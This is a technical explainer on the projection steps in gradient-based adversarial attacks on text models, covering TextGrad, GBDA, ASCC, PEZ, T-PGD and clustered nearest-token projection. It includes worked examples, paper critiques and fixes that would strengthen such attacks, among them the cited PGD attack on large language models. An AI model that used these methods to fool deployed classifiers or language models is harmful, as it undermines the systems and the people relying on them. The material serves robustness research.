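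A longer text adds terms to each sum but hardly changes the number of bisection steps. TextGrad's gradient steps have length 0.8 and start from values between 0 and 1, so two entries of a can differ by at most 1 + 0.8√2 ≈ 2.13. The search interval is therefore at most 3.13 wide, and 15 bisection steps are always enough for an error of 10⁻⁴. An implementation that returns the upper end of the final interval never exceeds the budget, because the sum at that end is at most k throughout the search.

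The projection can also be computed exactly. Some of its entries are 0, some are 1, and the rest equal aᵢ − μ. Once we know which entries are in which group, a single division gives μ. In the example, the third entry is 0 and the other three are strictly between 0 and 1, so μ = (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 1)/3 = 0.3. Wang and Lu (2015), in *Projection onto the capped simplex*, turned this into an algorithm for the case in which the sum must equal a given number, as it must when the budget binds. The algorithm sorts the entries and tries the possible numbers of zeros and ones until a combination satisfies the KKT conditions. In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the number of entries, but texts are short. For 50 entries, their C++ code took about 0.00002 seconds on a desktop processor from the late 2000s, while a general-purpose solver took 0.73 seconds.

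Wang and Lu also suggest a simpler method, which alternates between two easy projections: one onto the non-negative vectors with the required sum, and one onto the vectors with no entry above 1. Plain alternation converges to a point that satisfies both constraints, but not necessarily the nearest one. Starting from (2, 0.5, 0) with a required sum of 2, it converges to (1, 0.625, 0.375), whereas the projection is (1, 0.75, 0.25). An attack that used this method would still satisfy its constraints, but its updates would differ from those of PGD.

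### The simplex

For the candidates at one position, b is the point after the gradient step and u is its projection. The entries of u must be non-negative and sum to 1, so none can exceed 1 and the upper limit in C₂ holds automatically.

The Lagrangian is ½‖u − b‖² + τ(1ᵀu − 1). Unlike μ, the multiplier τ may be negative, because the sum must equal 1 exactly and a point can miss it in either direction. Minimising over each non-negative entry separately gives

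uⱼ = max(bⱼ − τ, 0),

and τ is the number for which these values sum to 1. Take b = (0.7, 0.5, −0.1). With τ = 0.1 the projection is (0.6, 0.4, 0). For b = (1.4, 0.2, −0.3), τ = 0.4 gives (1, 0, 0), a one-hot vector. A point whose entries are too small moves up instead: (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has τ ≈ −0.13 and becomes about (0.43, 0.33, 0.23).

Subtracting one common number also has a geometric explanation, given in *Hardware-Based Linear Program Decoding with the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2016), which uses the same projection to correct transmission errors. All points of the simplex have the same sum, so the vector (1, 1, ..., 1) is perpendicular to it. The shortest route from b to the plane that contains the simplex runs along that vector, changing every entry by the same amount. If the route ends at a point with negative entries, the projection sets some entries to 0 and shifts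 the rest further to restore the sum.

Adding the same number to every entry of b therefore leaves the projection unchanged. Only differences between the candidates' derivatives affect the result, which makes sense because a position must hold exactly one token. But TextGrad scales the gradient to length 1 before the projection removes the part that all candidates share, and that shared part can make up most of the step. Suppose a text has one position with two candidates, both at 0.5, and their derivatives are 1.0 and 0.9. After scaling, the step of length 0.8 lowers the two entries by 0.59 and 0.54, and the projection returns about 0.47 and 0.53. If the derivatives are instead 0.05 and −0.05, their difference is the same, but the projection returns 0 and 1. Subtracting the average derivative at each position before scaling would remove this effect.

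### Computing the threshold by sorting

Bisection works for τ as well, and Srikant and colleagues use it for both kinds of variable. But sorting gives the exact answer with little more effort. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, describe the following procedure:

1. Sort the entries of b from largest to smallest, and call them s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ ... ≥ sₘ.
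2. For each j, compute a trial threshold τⱼ = (s₁ + ... + sⱼ − 1)/j, which would be correct if exactly the j largest entries stayed positive.
3. Let ρ be the largest j for which sⱼ > τⱼ.
4. Set τ = (s₁ + ... + s_ρ − 1)/ρ, subtract it from every entry of b and replace negative results with 0.

For (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), the trial thresholds are −0.3, 0.1 and about 0.03. Only the first two entries exceed their thresholds, so ρ = 2 and τ = 0.1. For (1.4, 0.2, −0.3), the thresholds are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the first entry exceeds its threshold, so ρ = 1 and τ = 0.4.

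To see why this works, multiply the test sⱼ > τⱼ by j and rearrange it as

(s₁ − sⱼ) + (s₂ − sⱼ) + ... + (sⱼ − sⱼ) < 1.

As j grows, sⱼ never increases, so the left side never decreases. The test therefore passes for j = 1 to ρ and fails for every larger j. Since s_ρ passes, the ρ largest entries are above τ and stay positive. Since the next entry fails, (ρ + 1)s_{ρ+1} ≤ s₁ + ... + s_{ρ+1} − 1. Subtracting s_{ρ+1} from both sides and dividing by ρ gives s_{ρ+1} ≤ τ, so this entry and all smaller ones become 0. The positive values sum to 1 by the choice of τ, and all the KKT conditions hold. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a similar proof that uses only these conditions. They picture the entries as points on a line that slide together until those to the right of zero sum to 1.

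Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows in proportion to m log m for m candidates. Duchi and colleagues also give a version that avoids a full sort. It picks an entry at random, checks whether that entry stays positive, and discards every entry whose status this determines. Its expected running time is proportional to m. A third method, due to Michelot, subtracts an equal amount from every entry so that the sum is 1, permanently removes any negative entries, and repeats. It needs two rounds for (0.7, 0.5, −0.1). This method is easy to program, but *Fast Projection onto the Simplex and the l1 Ball* constructs inputs on which its running time grows with the square of m, and presents a faster exact algorithm.

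The choice hardly matters for TextGrad. Sorting 50 numbers takes a few hundred comparisons, and even 20 such sorts are negligible next to running BERT on 20 texts. It matters more when every token in the vocabulary is a candidate, as in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024). That attack uses the sorting method, which takes roughly a million operations per position and step for a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens.

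These projection methods predate their use in adversarial attacks. Duchi and colleagues trace the sorting idea to a 1984 paper and list several later rediscoveries, and *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) credits the threshold formula to work from 1974.

Two misprints could mislead anyone who implements the projections from the attack papers. The appendix by Srikant and colleagues swaps the formulas for z and uᵢ. The pseudocode by Geisler and colleagues omits a pair of brackets. Taken literally, it subtracts 1 from the average of the ρ largest entries instead of subtracting 1 from their sum and then dividing by ρ. For (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), this would give a threshold of −0.4 and the result (1.1, 0.9, 0.3), which sums to 2.3.

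### When the projection is a single token

The point (1.4, 0.2, −0.3) projected onto a corner of the simplex. In general, the projection of b is the one-hot vector for candidate j exactly when bⱼ exceeds every other entry by at least 1.

Suppose first that the projection is that one-hot vector. Then bⱼ − τ = 1, so τ = bⱼ − 1. The projection sets every other entry to 0, so each of them is at most τ, which is 1 below bⱼ. Conversely, suppose every other entry is at least 1 below bⱼ, and let τ = bⱼ − 1. Then max(bᵢ − τ, 0) is 1 for i = j and 0 for every other i. These values sum to 1 and satisfy the KKT conditions, so they form the projection.

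In the first example, (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), the largest entry leads by only 0.2, and two candidates keep nonzero probability. With just two candidates, a lead of t gives the leader a probability of (1 + t)/2, which rises linearly to its maximum of 1 at t = 1. One large enough step can therefore settle the choice of token.

Martins and Astudillo (2016) prove the same condition in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, where they call the projection sparsemax and use it to replace softmax in classifiers and neural networks. Softmax has no such condition, because it never assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For example, it turns (1.4, 0.2, −0.3) into about (0.67, 0.20, 0.12). *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) generalises the contrast to a broad family of loss functions. It links whether a loss has a margin, meaning a lead beyond which the loss is exactly zero, to whether the matching prediction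 function can output exact zeros. The sparsemax loss has a margin, but the logistic loss, which corresponds to softmax, does not.

Similarly, for the site variables, the projection onto C₁ has k ones and zeros elsewhere exactly when the k-th largest entry of a is at least 1 and exceeds the next largest by at least 1. With k = 2, (1.5, 1.3, 0.2, −0.1) projects to (1, 1, 0, 0). Any μ between 0.2 and 0.3 gives this result, so μ is not unique here, although the projection is. At such a point, every draw changes exactly k positions, so none exceeds the budget.

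### Why exact zeros appear

The projection subtracts a threshold from every entry and clips negative results to zero, so it can remove candidates that the gradient has not directly penalised. Suppose three candidates have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a step raises the first by 0.6 without changing the others. This gives (1.1, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to 1.6. The threshold is 0.2, so the projection is (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the third candidate drops out only because the first gained so much.

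The effect is larger with more candidates. If 50 candidates start with a probability of 0.02 each and a step of length 0.8 goes in a random direction, only about 14 are expected to keep a positive probability. This assumes the whole step falls on one position. When TextGrad divides a step of the same length among many positions, each position moves less and keeps more candidates.

A more obvious way to restore a sum of 1 is to clip the entries to [0, 1] and divide them by their sum. This also returns a point on the simplex, but usually not the nearest one. For (1.4, 0.2, −0.3), clipping gives (1, 0.2, 0), and dividing by 1.2 gives about (0.83, 0.17, 0). That point's squared distance from the starting point is 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the corner (1, 0, 0).

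Division keeps the ratios between the clipped entries, so positive entries stay positive, while the projection keeps the differences between the entries that remain positive, so 0.7 and 0.5 became 0.6 and 0.4. In an attack that draws 20 texts per iteration, a candidate left at 0.17 would appear in about three of them if its position changed every time. At the corner it would appear in none, and the attack would test the leading candidate on every draw.

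A probability of exactly zero can become positive again, because the next gradient step adds to the entry instead of multiplying it. If a step takes (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.5), the projection is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so the third candidate's probability rises from 0 to 0.4. Multiplicative updates, which rescale each probability by a factor, would leave it at zero. But the additive step can restore a candidate only if the candidate still receives a gradient, which in TextGrad requires that some draws change the token at its position.

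Sparsity helps most when the list of candidates is long. In one run that Geisler and colleagues plot, the average number of tokens with positive probability fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. The simplex projection caused only part of this drop, since they follow it with a second projection that limits an entropy measure and so concentrates the probabilities further.

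## Perturbing token embeddings: norm balls, convex hulls and nearest words

TextGrad adjusts probabilities and draws tokens from them. An attack can instead add a perturbation δ to the token embeddings, and researchers have used three kinds of constraint set in embedding space. A small ball around the original embedding usually contains no other token. The convex hull of the allowed substitutes has tokens at its corners, but most of its points are mixtures of the substitutes' embeddings. The set of all token embeddings contains only tokens, but it is not convex, and projecting onto it can stop an attack from moving at all.

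### A ball around the original embedding

If δ may have a length of at most ε, the projection is

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖).

Euclidean projection onto the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around zero leaves a perturbation δ unchanged if its length is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. By the triangle inequality, every point of the ball is at least ‖δ‖ − ε away from a δ outside it. The shrunken perturbation is exactly that far away, so no allowed point is closer. With ε = 0.25, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes (0.15, 0.2).

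The clipping version limits each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε, as PGD does with pixels. It turns the same perturbation into (0.25, 0.25). With the same ε, this version allows much longer perturbations than the other, because a clipped perturbation in d dimensions can be √d times as long as ε. For GPT-2 Small, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, that is about 28 times ε.

The limit can apply to each token or to the whole text. With one limit for the whole text, an attack may use all of ε on one position, or move each of 20 positions by about 0.22ε. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trains GPT-2 Small on perturbed embeddings and limits each token separately. The radius is 5 to 10% of the average embedding norm, and the attack takes ten steps with a projection after each. On a copy of the model without this training,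 the attack raised the average loss per token by 1.64, multiplying perplexity by about five.

If the ball around a token's embedding contains no other token's embedding, no text produces the perturbed embeddings inside it. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the median token in BERT-tiny, at least one coordinate has to move by 0.106 to reach the nearest neighbour, more than three times as far as for the closest pair of tokens.

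Rounding the result to the nearest tokens at the end often fails too. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimised an embedding that strongly changed how reasoning models behave. Replacing it with the nearest token embedding typically returned the loss to its level before the optimisation, because the replacement moved the embedding too far to preserve the effect. Adding noise during the optimisation or projecting at intervals did not fully solve the problem.

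A larger ball contains other tokens, but they may not be suitable substitutes, because a ball that reaches one distant synonym extends just as far in every other direction.

### The convex hull of the allowed substitutes

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, start from a list of allowed substitutes for each word, which includes the word itself. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches the convex hull of the substitutes' embeddings. This is the smallest convex set that contains them all, and it consists of every weighted average

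v = Σⱼ wⱼ E(sⱼ), with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

The weights w, like TextGrad's substitution variables, lie on the probability simplex. The resulting point is a real token's embedding when w is one-hot, but usually not otherwise.

Suppose the original word lies at (0, 0) and its only substitute at (1, 1). Their convex hull is the line segment between them. The smallest box that contains both words, with sides parallel to the axes, is a square that includes points such as (1, 0), which is not a mixture of the two. A ball centered on the original word needs a radius of √2 to reach the substitute, so it also contains (−1, −1), which lies in the opposite direction. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. The hull of seven words has at most six dimensions, while a ball in GPT-2's embedding space has 768.

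ASCC avoids projection by computing the weights with a softmax:

wⱼ = exp(ŵⱼ) / Σₗ exp(ŵₗ).

The new variables ŵⱼ can be any real numbers, so ordinary gradient steps on them never leave the hull. Dong and colleagues chose these variables because a projection in embedding space needs the corners of the hull, which move whenever training changes the embeddings. Projecting the weights onto the simplex by sorting would also avoid that problem.

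The softmax has a drawback of its own. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed embedding v, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂ŵⱼ = wⱼ (g·E(sⱼ) − g·v).

The factor wⱼ gives a substitute with a weight of 0.01 very little gradient, even if it would be a good choice. ASCC uses the Adam optimiser, which offsets much of this effect by dividing each derivative by a running measure of its size.

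Softmax weights are also never exactly 0 or 1, so an attack that only maximised the loss could settle on an even mixture of several words. ASCC therefore maximises

ℓ − α · (average of H(wᵢ) over all positions i), where H(w) = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ.

H is the entropy of the weights. For two substitutes it is 0.69 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.33 at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.06 at (0.99, 0.01). The attack's objective improves as H falls, which favors putting nearly all the weight on a single word, and the coefficient α controls the strength of this effect. The entropy term encourages real words but doesn't guarantee them, so an attacker who needs text still has to round the result.

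Dong and colleagues tested the entropy term indirectly, by training classifiers on the points that ASCC found and then attacking them with real word substitutions. On film reviews, raising α from 0 to 10 increased accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, and from 75.1% to 78.2% under a genetic algorithm. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gains were 1.4 and 2.9 points. At α = 15, three of the four accuracies fell. A strong enough entropy term leaves the attack too little freedom to find damaging points.

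### Projecting onto the nearest token

An attack that must produce text after every step can use the set of token embeddings as its constraint set. It then projects each position separately, using a nearest-neighbour search over the vocabulary.

Expanding the squared distance shows which token the search selects. Let a be the embedding of the current token, g the gradient of the loss that the attack minimises, and η the step size. The step ends at a − ηg, and the squared distance from there to another token's embedding b is

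‖b − a‖² + 2η g·(b − a) + η²‖g‖².

The last term is the same for every token. Dropping it and dividing by 2η leaves the score

g·(b − a) + ‖b − a‖²/(2η),

and the projection selects the token with the lowest score. The first term is HotFlip's estimate of how much the swap would change the loss, and the second is a penalty on distance. With a very large η the penalty disappears, and the attack makes HotFlip's favourite swap at every position at once. The current token always scores 0. With a small η the penalty outweighs the estimate for every other token, and nothing changes.

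Suppose there are two tokens, at 0 and 1 on a line, and the loss falls with slope 1 from 0 toward 1. A step of 0.3 from token 0 ends at 0.3. The nearest token is 0, so the projection moves the point back. Every later iteration computes the same gradient, takes the same step and returns to 0. The projection would move the point to token 1 only if the step were longer than 0.5.

PGD cannot get stuck this way on a convex set. If a step leaves the iterate unchanged there, no direction the set allows improves the objective to first order, so a different step size would not help. On a finite set, the iterate may stay unchanged only because the step was too short.

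The steps often have to be much longer than half the distance between tokens, because the gradient rarely points straight at one. If it pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best-aligned of 50,000 tokens would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. The step would then have to be more than three times as long as the distance to that token. Some gradient attacks on embeddings use far smaller steps. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) attack Google's language model Gemma 2 9B with a minimum step size of 0.000002, while 99% of token pairs in their sample are more than 0.025 apart. Their attack works because it never projects, since with a projection after each such step it would almost never leave its starting text.

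Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, describe the same loop and built an attack that escapes it. They minimise

−ℓ + α Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖,

where ℓ is the classifier's loss and rᵢ the perturbation at position i. The sum of lengths favours changing a few positions a lot over changing many a little. The attack starts with a high α and lowers it if it finds no adversarial example.

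For the projection, Sadrizadeh and colleagues choose the token with the highest cosine similarity. (Their formula has "argmin" where it should have "argmax".) This is a Euclidean projection only if all embeddings have the same length. For example, a token at (3, 0) has a higher cosine similarity to the point (1, 0) than a token at (0.9, 0.3) does, although the second token is much closer.

The attack reduced the accuracy of GPT-2 classifiers from 94.8% to 0.4% on news topics and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews. Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared it with GBDA, an attack that optimises a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. Their attack reduced accuracy further than GBDA in three of four comparisons. In all four, however, the attack that reduced accuracy further also produced texts less similar to the originals, so neither was clearly better.

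### Keeping an unprojected running point

An attack can escape the loop by accumulating its steps in a continuous running point and using the projection only to convert that point to text. In the example with two tokens, the running point moves from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, where the nearest token is 1.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in PEZ, a method for finding prompts. PEZ computes the gradient at the tokens nearest to the running point, then applies it to the running point. The model therefore receives only real tokens. The gradient is a straight-through estimate, like TextGrad's. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) classes PEZ as a version of PGD whose path may leave the set of tokens.

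Wen and colleagues took the idea from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. In that field, optimisers that keep continuous weights in the background had replaced those that round after every step. This approach allows shorter steps. In their classification experiments, Wen and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ, compared with 1 to 10 for two methods that project after every step.

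A running point can still alternate between 0.3 and 0.6 if the gradient at token 1 points back toward token 0, and the text then alternates between the two tokens. An attack should therefore keep the best text found rather than the last. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* does this with PEZ over 3,000 steps.

The attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues stores every sentence it has produced. It continues from the projected embeddings if the projected sentence is new, and from the unprojected ones if the sentence is a repeat. In the two-token example, the attack takes three steps. The first produces the original sentence, which the attack stores before returning to 0. The second produces the same sentence again, so the attack continues from 0.3, and the third step reaches 0.6.

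This check applies to the whole sentence, so it can discard progress at individual positions. Suppose one position has moved 0.4 of the way to a new token when another position switches. The sentence is now new, so the attack projects every position, and the first one loses its progress, which PEZ would keep.

T-PGD (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*) also continues from the undecoded point, but it decodes with BERT instead of a nearest-neighbour search. It passes the perturbed embeddings through the first 7, 10 or 11 layers of a BERT model, depending on the dataset, and then applies the masked-language-model head. This is the output layer BERT uses to predict hidden words, and it scores every token in the vocabulary at each position. The vector at each position by then also carries information about the surrounding words, so the decoded token can fit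 its context, whereas a nearest-neighbour search treats each position separately.

This decoding is not a Euclidean projection, and even an unperturbed text may not decode to itself. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a loss term that rewards perturbations from which BERT can still reconstruct the original. Without this term, the attack success rate against BERT on film reviews rose from 97% to 100%, but similarity to the original texts fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The attack also limits the total perturbation to a ball. The formula shows a projection, but according to the accompanying text, the attack re-initialises a perturbation that leaves the ball, which would discard the accumulated steps.

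T-PGD computes gradients on its own BERT model and needs only the predicted labels from the model under attack. Against BERT classifiers, its attack success rate was 97.0% on film reviews, 94.0% on MNLI and 94.5% on AG News, compared with 90.4%, 87.7% and 81.3% for BERT-ATTACK. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance, the success rate on film reviews fell to 47.5%, so about half of the successes depended on the gradient.

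Some of those successful attacks probably changed the meaning of the text. Human judges assigned the correct label to 92% of the original film reviews, but only 68% of T-PGD's adversarial versions and 48% of BERT-ATTACK's.

T-PGD takes many short steps. With a limit of 500 steps per round, its attack success rate against an XLNet film-review classifier was 89.3%, with about 90 queries. The main result was 97.3% with 211 queries.

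### The cost of the search and a clustering shortcut

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the smallest version has 768 numbers in each embedding. Comparing one point with every token takes 50,257 × 768 ≈ 39 million multiplications, and the attack repeats this for every position at every step. A news text of 43 tokens, the average length in the experiments of Sadrizadeh and her co-authors, therefore requires about 1.7 billion multiplications per step.

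For GPT-2 Small, this search accounts for less than a fifth of the multiplications. Apart from the embeddings, the model has about 85 million parameters, and a forward pass uses nearly all of them once per token. The backward pass to the embeddings needs about as many multiplications again. This count suggests that the search is not the main bottleneck, although *K-PGD*, an anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2026, says it is. An inefficient implementation could make the search take a larger share of the running time.

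The shortcut scales all token embeddings to length 1 in advance, groups similar ones into clusters with k-means, and represents each cluster by its centroid, the cluster's average direction. At each step, it compares the new point with the centroids and searches only the tokens in the closest clusters. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, searching the closest 10 takes 1,024 + 10 × 50,257/1,024 ≈ 1,515 comparisons instead of 50,257.

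The nearest token may be in a cluster that the shortlist leaves out. *K-PGD* therefore includes an error certificate, which limits how much better a missed token could be. Each cluster has a radius R, the largest distance from its centroid to any of its tokens. If the new point, scaled to length 1, has similarity s with the centroid, its similarity with every token in the cluster lies between s − R and s + R. The certificate is

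c = max(0, highest s + R among excluded clusters − highest s − R among kept clusters).

Suppose the best kept cluster has s = 0.8 and the best excluded one has s = 0.5. If both radii are 0.1, the kept cluster contains a token with a similarity of at least 0.7, and no token in the excluded cluster exceeds 0.6. The certificate is 0, so the shortlist contains the nearest token. If both radii are 0.5, the two limits are 0.3 and 1.0, and the certificate is 0.7, which is almost uninformative because similarities cannot exceed 1. Replacing the 0.3 with the similarity of the best token found would tighten the certificate without extra computation.

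The convergence theorem in *K-PGD* builds on this certificate. Let p be the point after the gradient step, and x and x⁺ the projected points before and after the update. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and η ≤ 1/β, then

f(x⁺) ≤ f(x) − ½(1/η − β)‖x⁺ − x‖² + c‖p‖/η.

So a long move must lower the loss, apart from an error proportional to c. Since the loss cannot fall forever, a long run must contain at least one short move, up to an error that depends on the average certificate. But the theorem does not guarantee that the attack makes progress. A run that is stuck at its first token also satisfies it, because all its moves have length zero.

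The experiments attack GPT-2 with exact and clustered projection at 11 settings, which start with 2¹⁰ to 2²⁰ clusters. Four of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Clusters | Success rate, exact | Success rate, clustered | Share of tokens changed, exact | Share of tokens changed, clustered | Seconds per iteration, exact | Seconds per iteration, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 0.615 | 0.855 | 0.078 | 0.182 | 0.145 | 0.070 |
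| 2¹³ | 0.720 | 0.880 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
| 2¹⁶ | 0.840 | 0.935 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.750 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.189 | 0.140 | 1.135 | 1.109 |

The approximate projection had the higher success rate at all 11 settings, which is odd because it is meant to approximate the exact projection. At 2¹⁰ clusters it also changed more than twice as many tokens, so its changes were less tightly limited. Clustering was faster than the exact projection at seven settings and slower at four.

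A bigger problem is that the results for exact projection change from row to row. Exact projection uses no clusters, so its success rate should vary only randomly, but it rises from 0.615 to 0.930, with reported uncertainties of around 0.02. Something other than the number of clusters must have differed between the settings, and it may also explain part of the gap between the methods. From 2¹⁶ upward, the clusters also outnumber the tokens in the vocabulary, so comparing a point with all the centroids takes more computation than the full search unless the implementation drops empty clusters.

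The paper does not report certificate values for its experiments either, so it does not show how often the shortlist missed the nearest token. ICLR had finished selecting its 2026 papers by the end of March, but the paper still circulates as an anonymous manuscript under review, and it is unclear whether the conference accepted it.

Clustering could raise the success rate by breaking the loop as a side effect. If the current token lies near the edge of its cluster and the search shortlists only a few clusters, a small step can drop that cluster from the shortlist. The search must then return a different token, even though the current one is still the nearest. This would fit the results with 2¹⁰ to 2¹² clusters, where the clustered attack changed more tokens and succeeded more often, but it would not explain those with 2¹⁵ or more, where the attack changed fewer tokens and still succeeded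 more often. Always including the current token in the search would test this explanation.

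## Keeping the text fluent and its meaning unchanged

Making few changes, keeping the text fluent and preserving its meaning are separate requirements. Changing one word of "the food was good" can produce "the food was bad", which is fluent but means the opposite, or "the food were good", which keeps the meaning but is ungrammatical. "We enjoyed what we ate" is fluent and means much the same as the original, but it changes almost every word.

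An attack can enforce fluency and unchanged meaning with hard constraints or penalties. A hard constraint excludes any text that violates it, however well that text fools the classifier. A penalty is added to the attack's loss, so a large enough gain in fooling the classifier can outweigh it. TextGrad uses both. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses only penalties in its attack, GBDA.

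| Requirement | TextGrad | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Few changes | Hard limit k on the sum of the site variables | No limit |
| Fluent text | Penalty, then a choice by perplexity | Penalty |
| Unchanged meaning | Filters on the candidate lists | Penalty |

TextGrad's loss has no term for meaning, so once the filters have removed antonyms and other unsuitable candidates, nothing in the optimisation favours a synonym over any other remaining word.

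### TextGrad's fluency term

A masked language model assigns every token a probability at each position. Let ℓ_mlm(t) be the negative logarithm of the probability of token t at its position, so that predictable tokens have low values. Replacing the original token xᵢ with candidate sᵢⱼ changes this value by ℓ_mlm(sᵢⱼ) − ℓ_mlm(xᵢ). The change matters only if the attack alters position i and picks candidate j there, so Hou and colleagues multiply it by both variables and add up the results:

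ℓ_reg = Σᵢ zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ (ℓ_mlm(sᵢⱼ) − ℓ_mlm(xᵢ)).

Suppose position 1 has z = 1, an original loss of 2.0, and two candidates with losses of 2.5 and 4.0 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Position 2 has z = 0.5, an original loss of 3.0, and a single chosen candidate with a loss of 2.6. Their contributions are

1 × (0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4.0 − 2.0) = 0.8 and 0.5 × (2.6 − 3.0) = −0.2,

which gives a total of 0.6.

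The second contribution is negative because the candidate is more predictable than the original word, by a factor of e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. The derivative with respect to z₂ is −0.4, so a descent step makes this change more likely even if it doesn't help fool the classifier. At position 1 the derivative is 0.8, which favours keeping the original word. Without the subtraction of ℓ_mlm(xᵢ), every change would make a positive contribution, and the term would push all the site variables toward 0.

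Rewarding predictable words can change a sentence's meaning, because unusual words often carry much of the information. In "the food was sublime", both "good" and "bad" are probably more predictable than "sublime".

The term scores each candidate as if the rest of the text were unchanged, so the values of ℓ_mlm are fixed. TextGrad also draws positions and candidates independently. The average penalty over drawn texts therefore equals the relaxed value, which is 0.6 in the example. The gradient of this term is unbiased, unlike that of the attack loss.

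Like the candidate lists, the term misses interactions between replacements. In "the deer runs", for example, replacing "deer" with "horse" or "runs" with "run" leaves the sentence correct, so each replacement may add only a small penalty. Making both produces the ungrammatical "the horse run", but the term still adds only the two small penalties. The term can also penalise correct text too heavily. Changing "the horse runs" to "the horses run" requires two replacements that are each ungrammatical alone, so the term penalises two mistakes although the finished text contains none. With a budget of five replacements, up to ten pairs can interact, and the problem is probably worst for neighbouring words.

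### Why TextGrad uses a margin loss

TextGrad adds the fluency term to the margin loss

max(Z_original − max Z_other, 0),

where Z stands for a logit. Let d be the difference between the two logits. While d is positive, the loss falls by 1 whenever d falls by 1. Once the attack succeeds, the loss is zero and only the fluency term still contributes to the gradient.

Many other attacks try to raise the cross-entropy, which means minimising log p, where p is the probability of the original label. With two classes, the slope of log p with respect to d is 1 − p. In the earlier example, "the food was good" has d = 3 and a slope of only 0.05. For "the food was decent", d is −0.5 and the attack has already succeeded, but the slope has risen to 0.62, and it reaches 0.95 at d = −3.

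Cross-entropy therefore pushes the attack weakly while the classifier is confident in the original label, and most strongly after the attack has succeeded. If the fluency penalty has constant strength, this would tend to favour fluency too much at first and too little later. Hou and colleagues chose the margin loss to avoid this. Their ablation covers restarts and sampling but not the choice of loss, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

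When all 20 drawn texts fool the classifier, only the fluency gradient remains. If TextGrad scales the combined gradient to length 1, as its description suggests, it takes a full step toward fluency however small that gradient is. This step can undo a replacement the attack needed, so that some of the next draws fail and the margin loss becomes active again. The attack may therefore oscillate around the point where the prediction changes.

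GBDA uses the same loss with an extra margin κ:

max(Z_original − max Z_other + κ, 0).

Guo and colleagues choose κ from 3, 5 and 10. With κ = 3, "the food was decent" still has a loss of 2.5. The extra margin probably helps because GBDA optimises mixtures of tokens, and a real text drawn from a mixture may fool the classifier less strongly than the mixture did.

### Choosing the final text by perplexity

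TextGrad uses GPT-2 to score each of its successful final draws as a whole text, then picks the most fluent. This step can therefore reject "the horse run", which the fluency term could not.

Selecting the draw with the lowest perplexity also gives TextGrad an advantage in the evaluation, because Hou and colleagues measure fluency with a larger model from the same family. If 20 successful draws are independent and their perplexities typically vary by 10%, the lowest is on average about 17% below the median. TextGrad's perplexity on film reviews is only 7% lower than BAE-R's, so selection alone could explain the difference.

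Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so a single error has little effect on it in a long text. If a replacement is 20 times less probable than the original word and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by 16% in a 20-token text but only 1.5% in a 200-token text. A reader may notice the odd word just as easily in both.

Averages over many texts have the opposite problem, since a few extreme values can dominate them. If five texts have a perplexity of 50 and a sixth has 5,000, the mean is 875 and the median is 50. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports medians for this reason.

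### GBDA: penalties instead of a budget

GBDA has no site variables. At each position, it keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The original token starts with a score of 12 or 15, and all others start at 0. With 30,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and a score of 15 gives it about 99%. GBDA starts close to the original text, but no rule requires it to stay close.

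To obtain gradients, Guo and colleagues replace the random choice of a token with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax:

π̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T).

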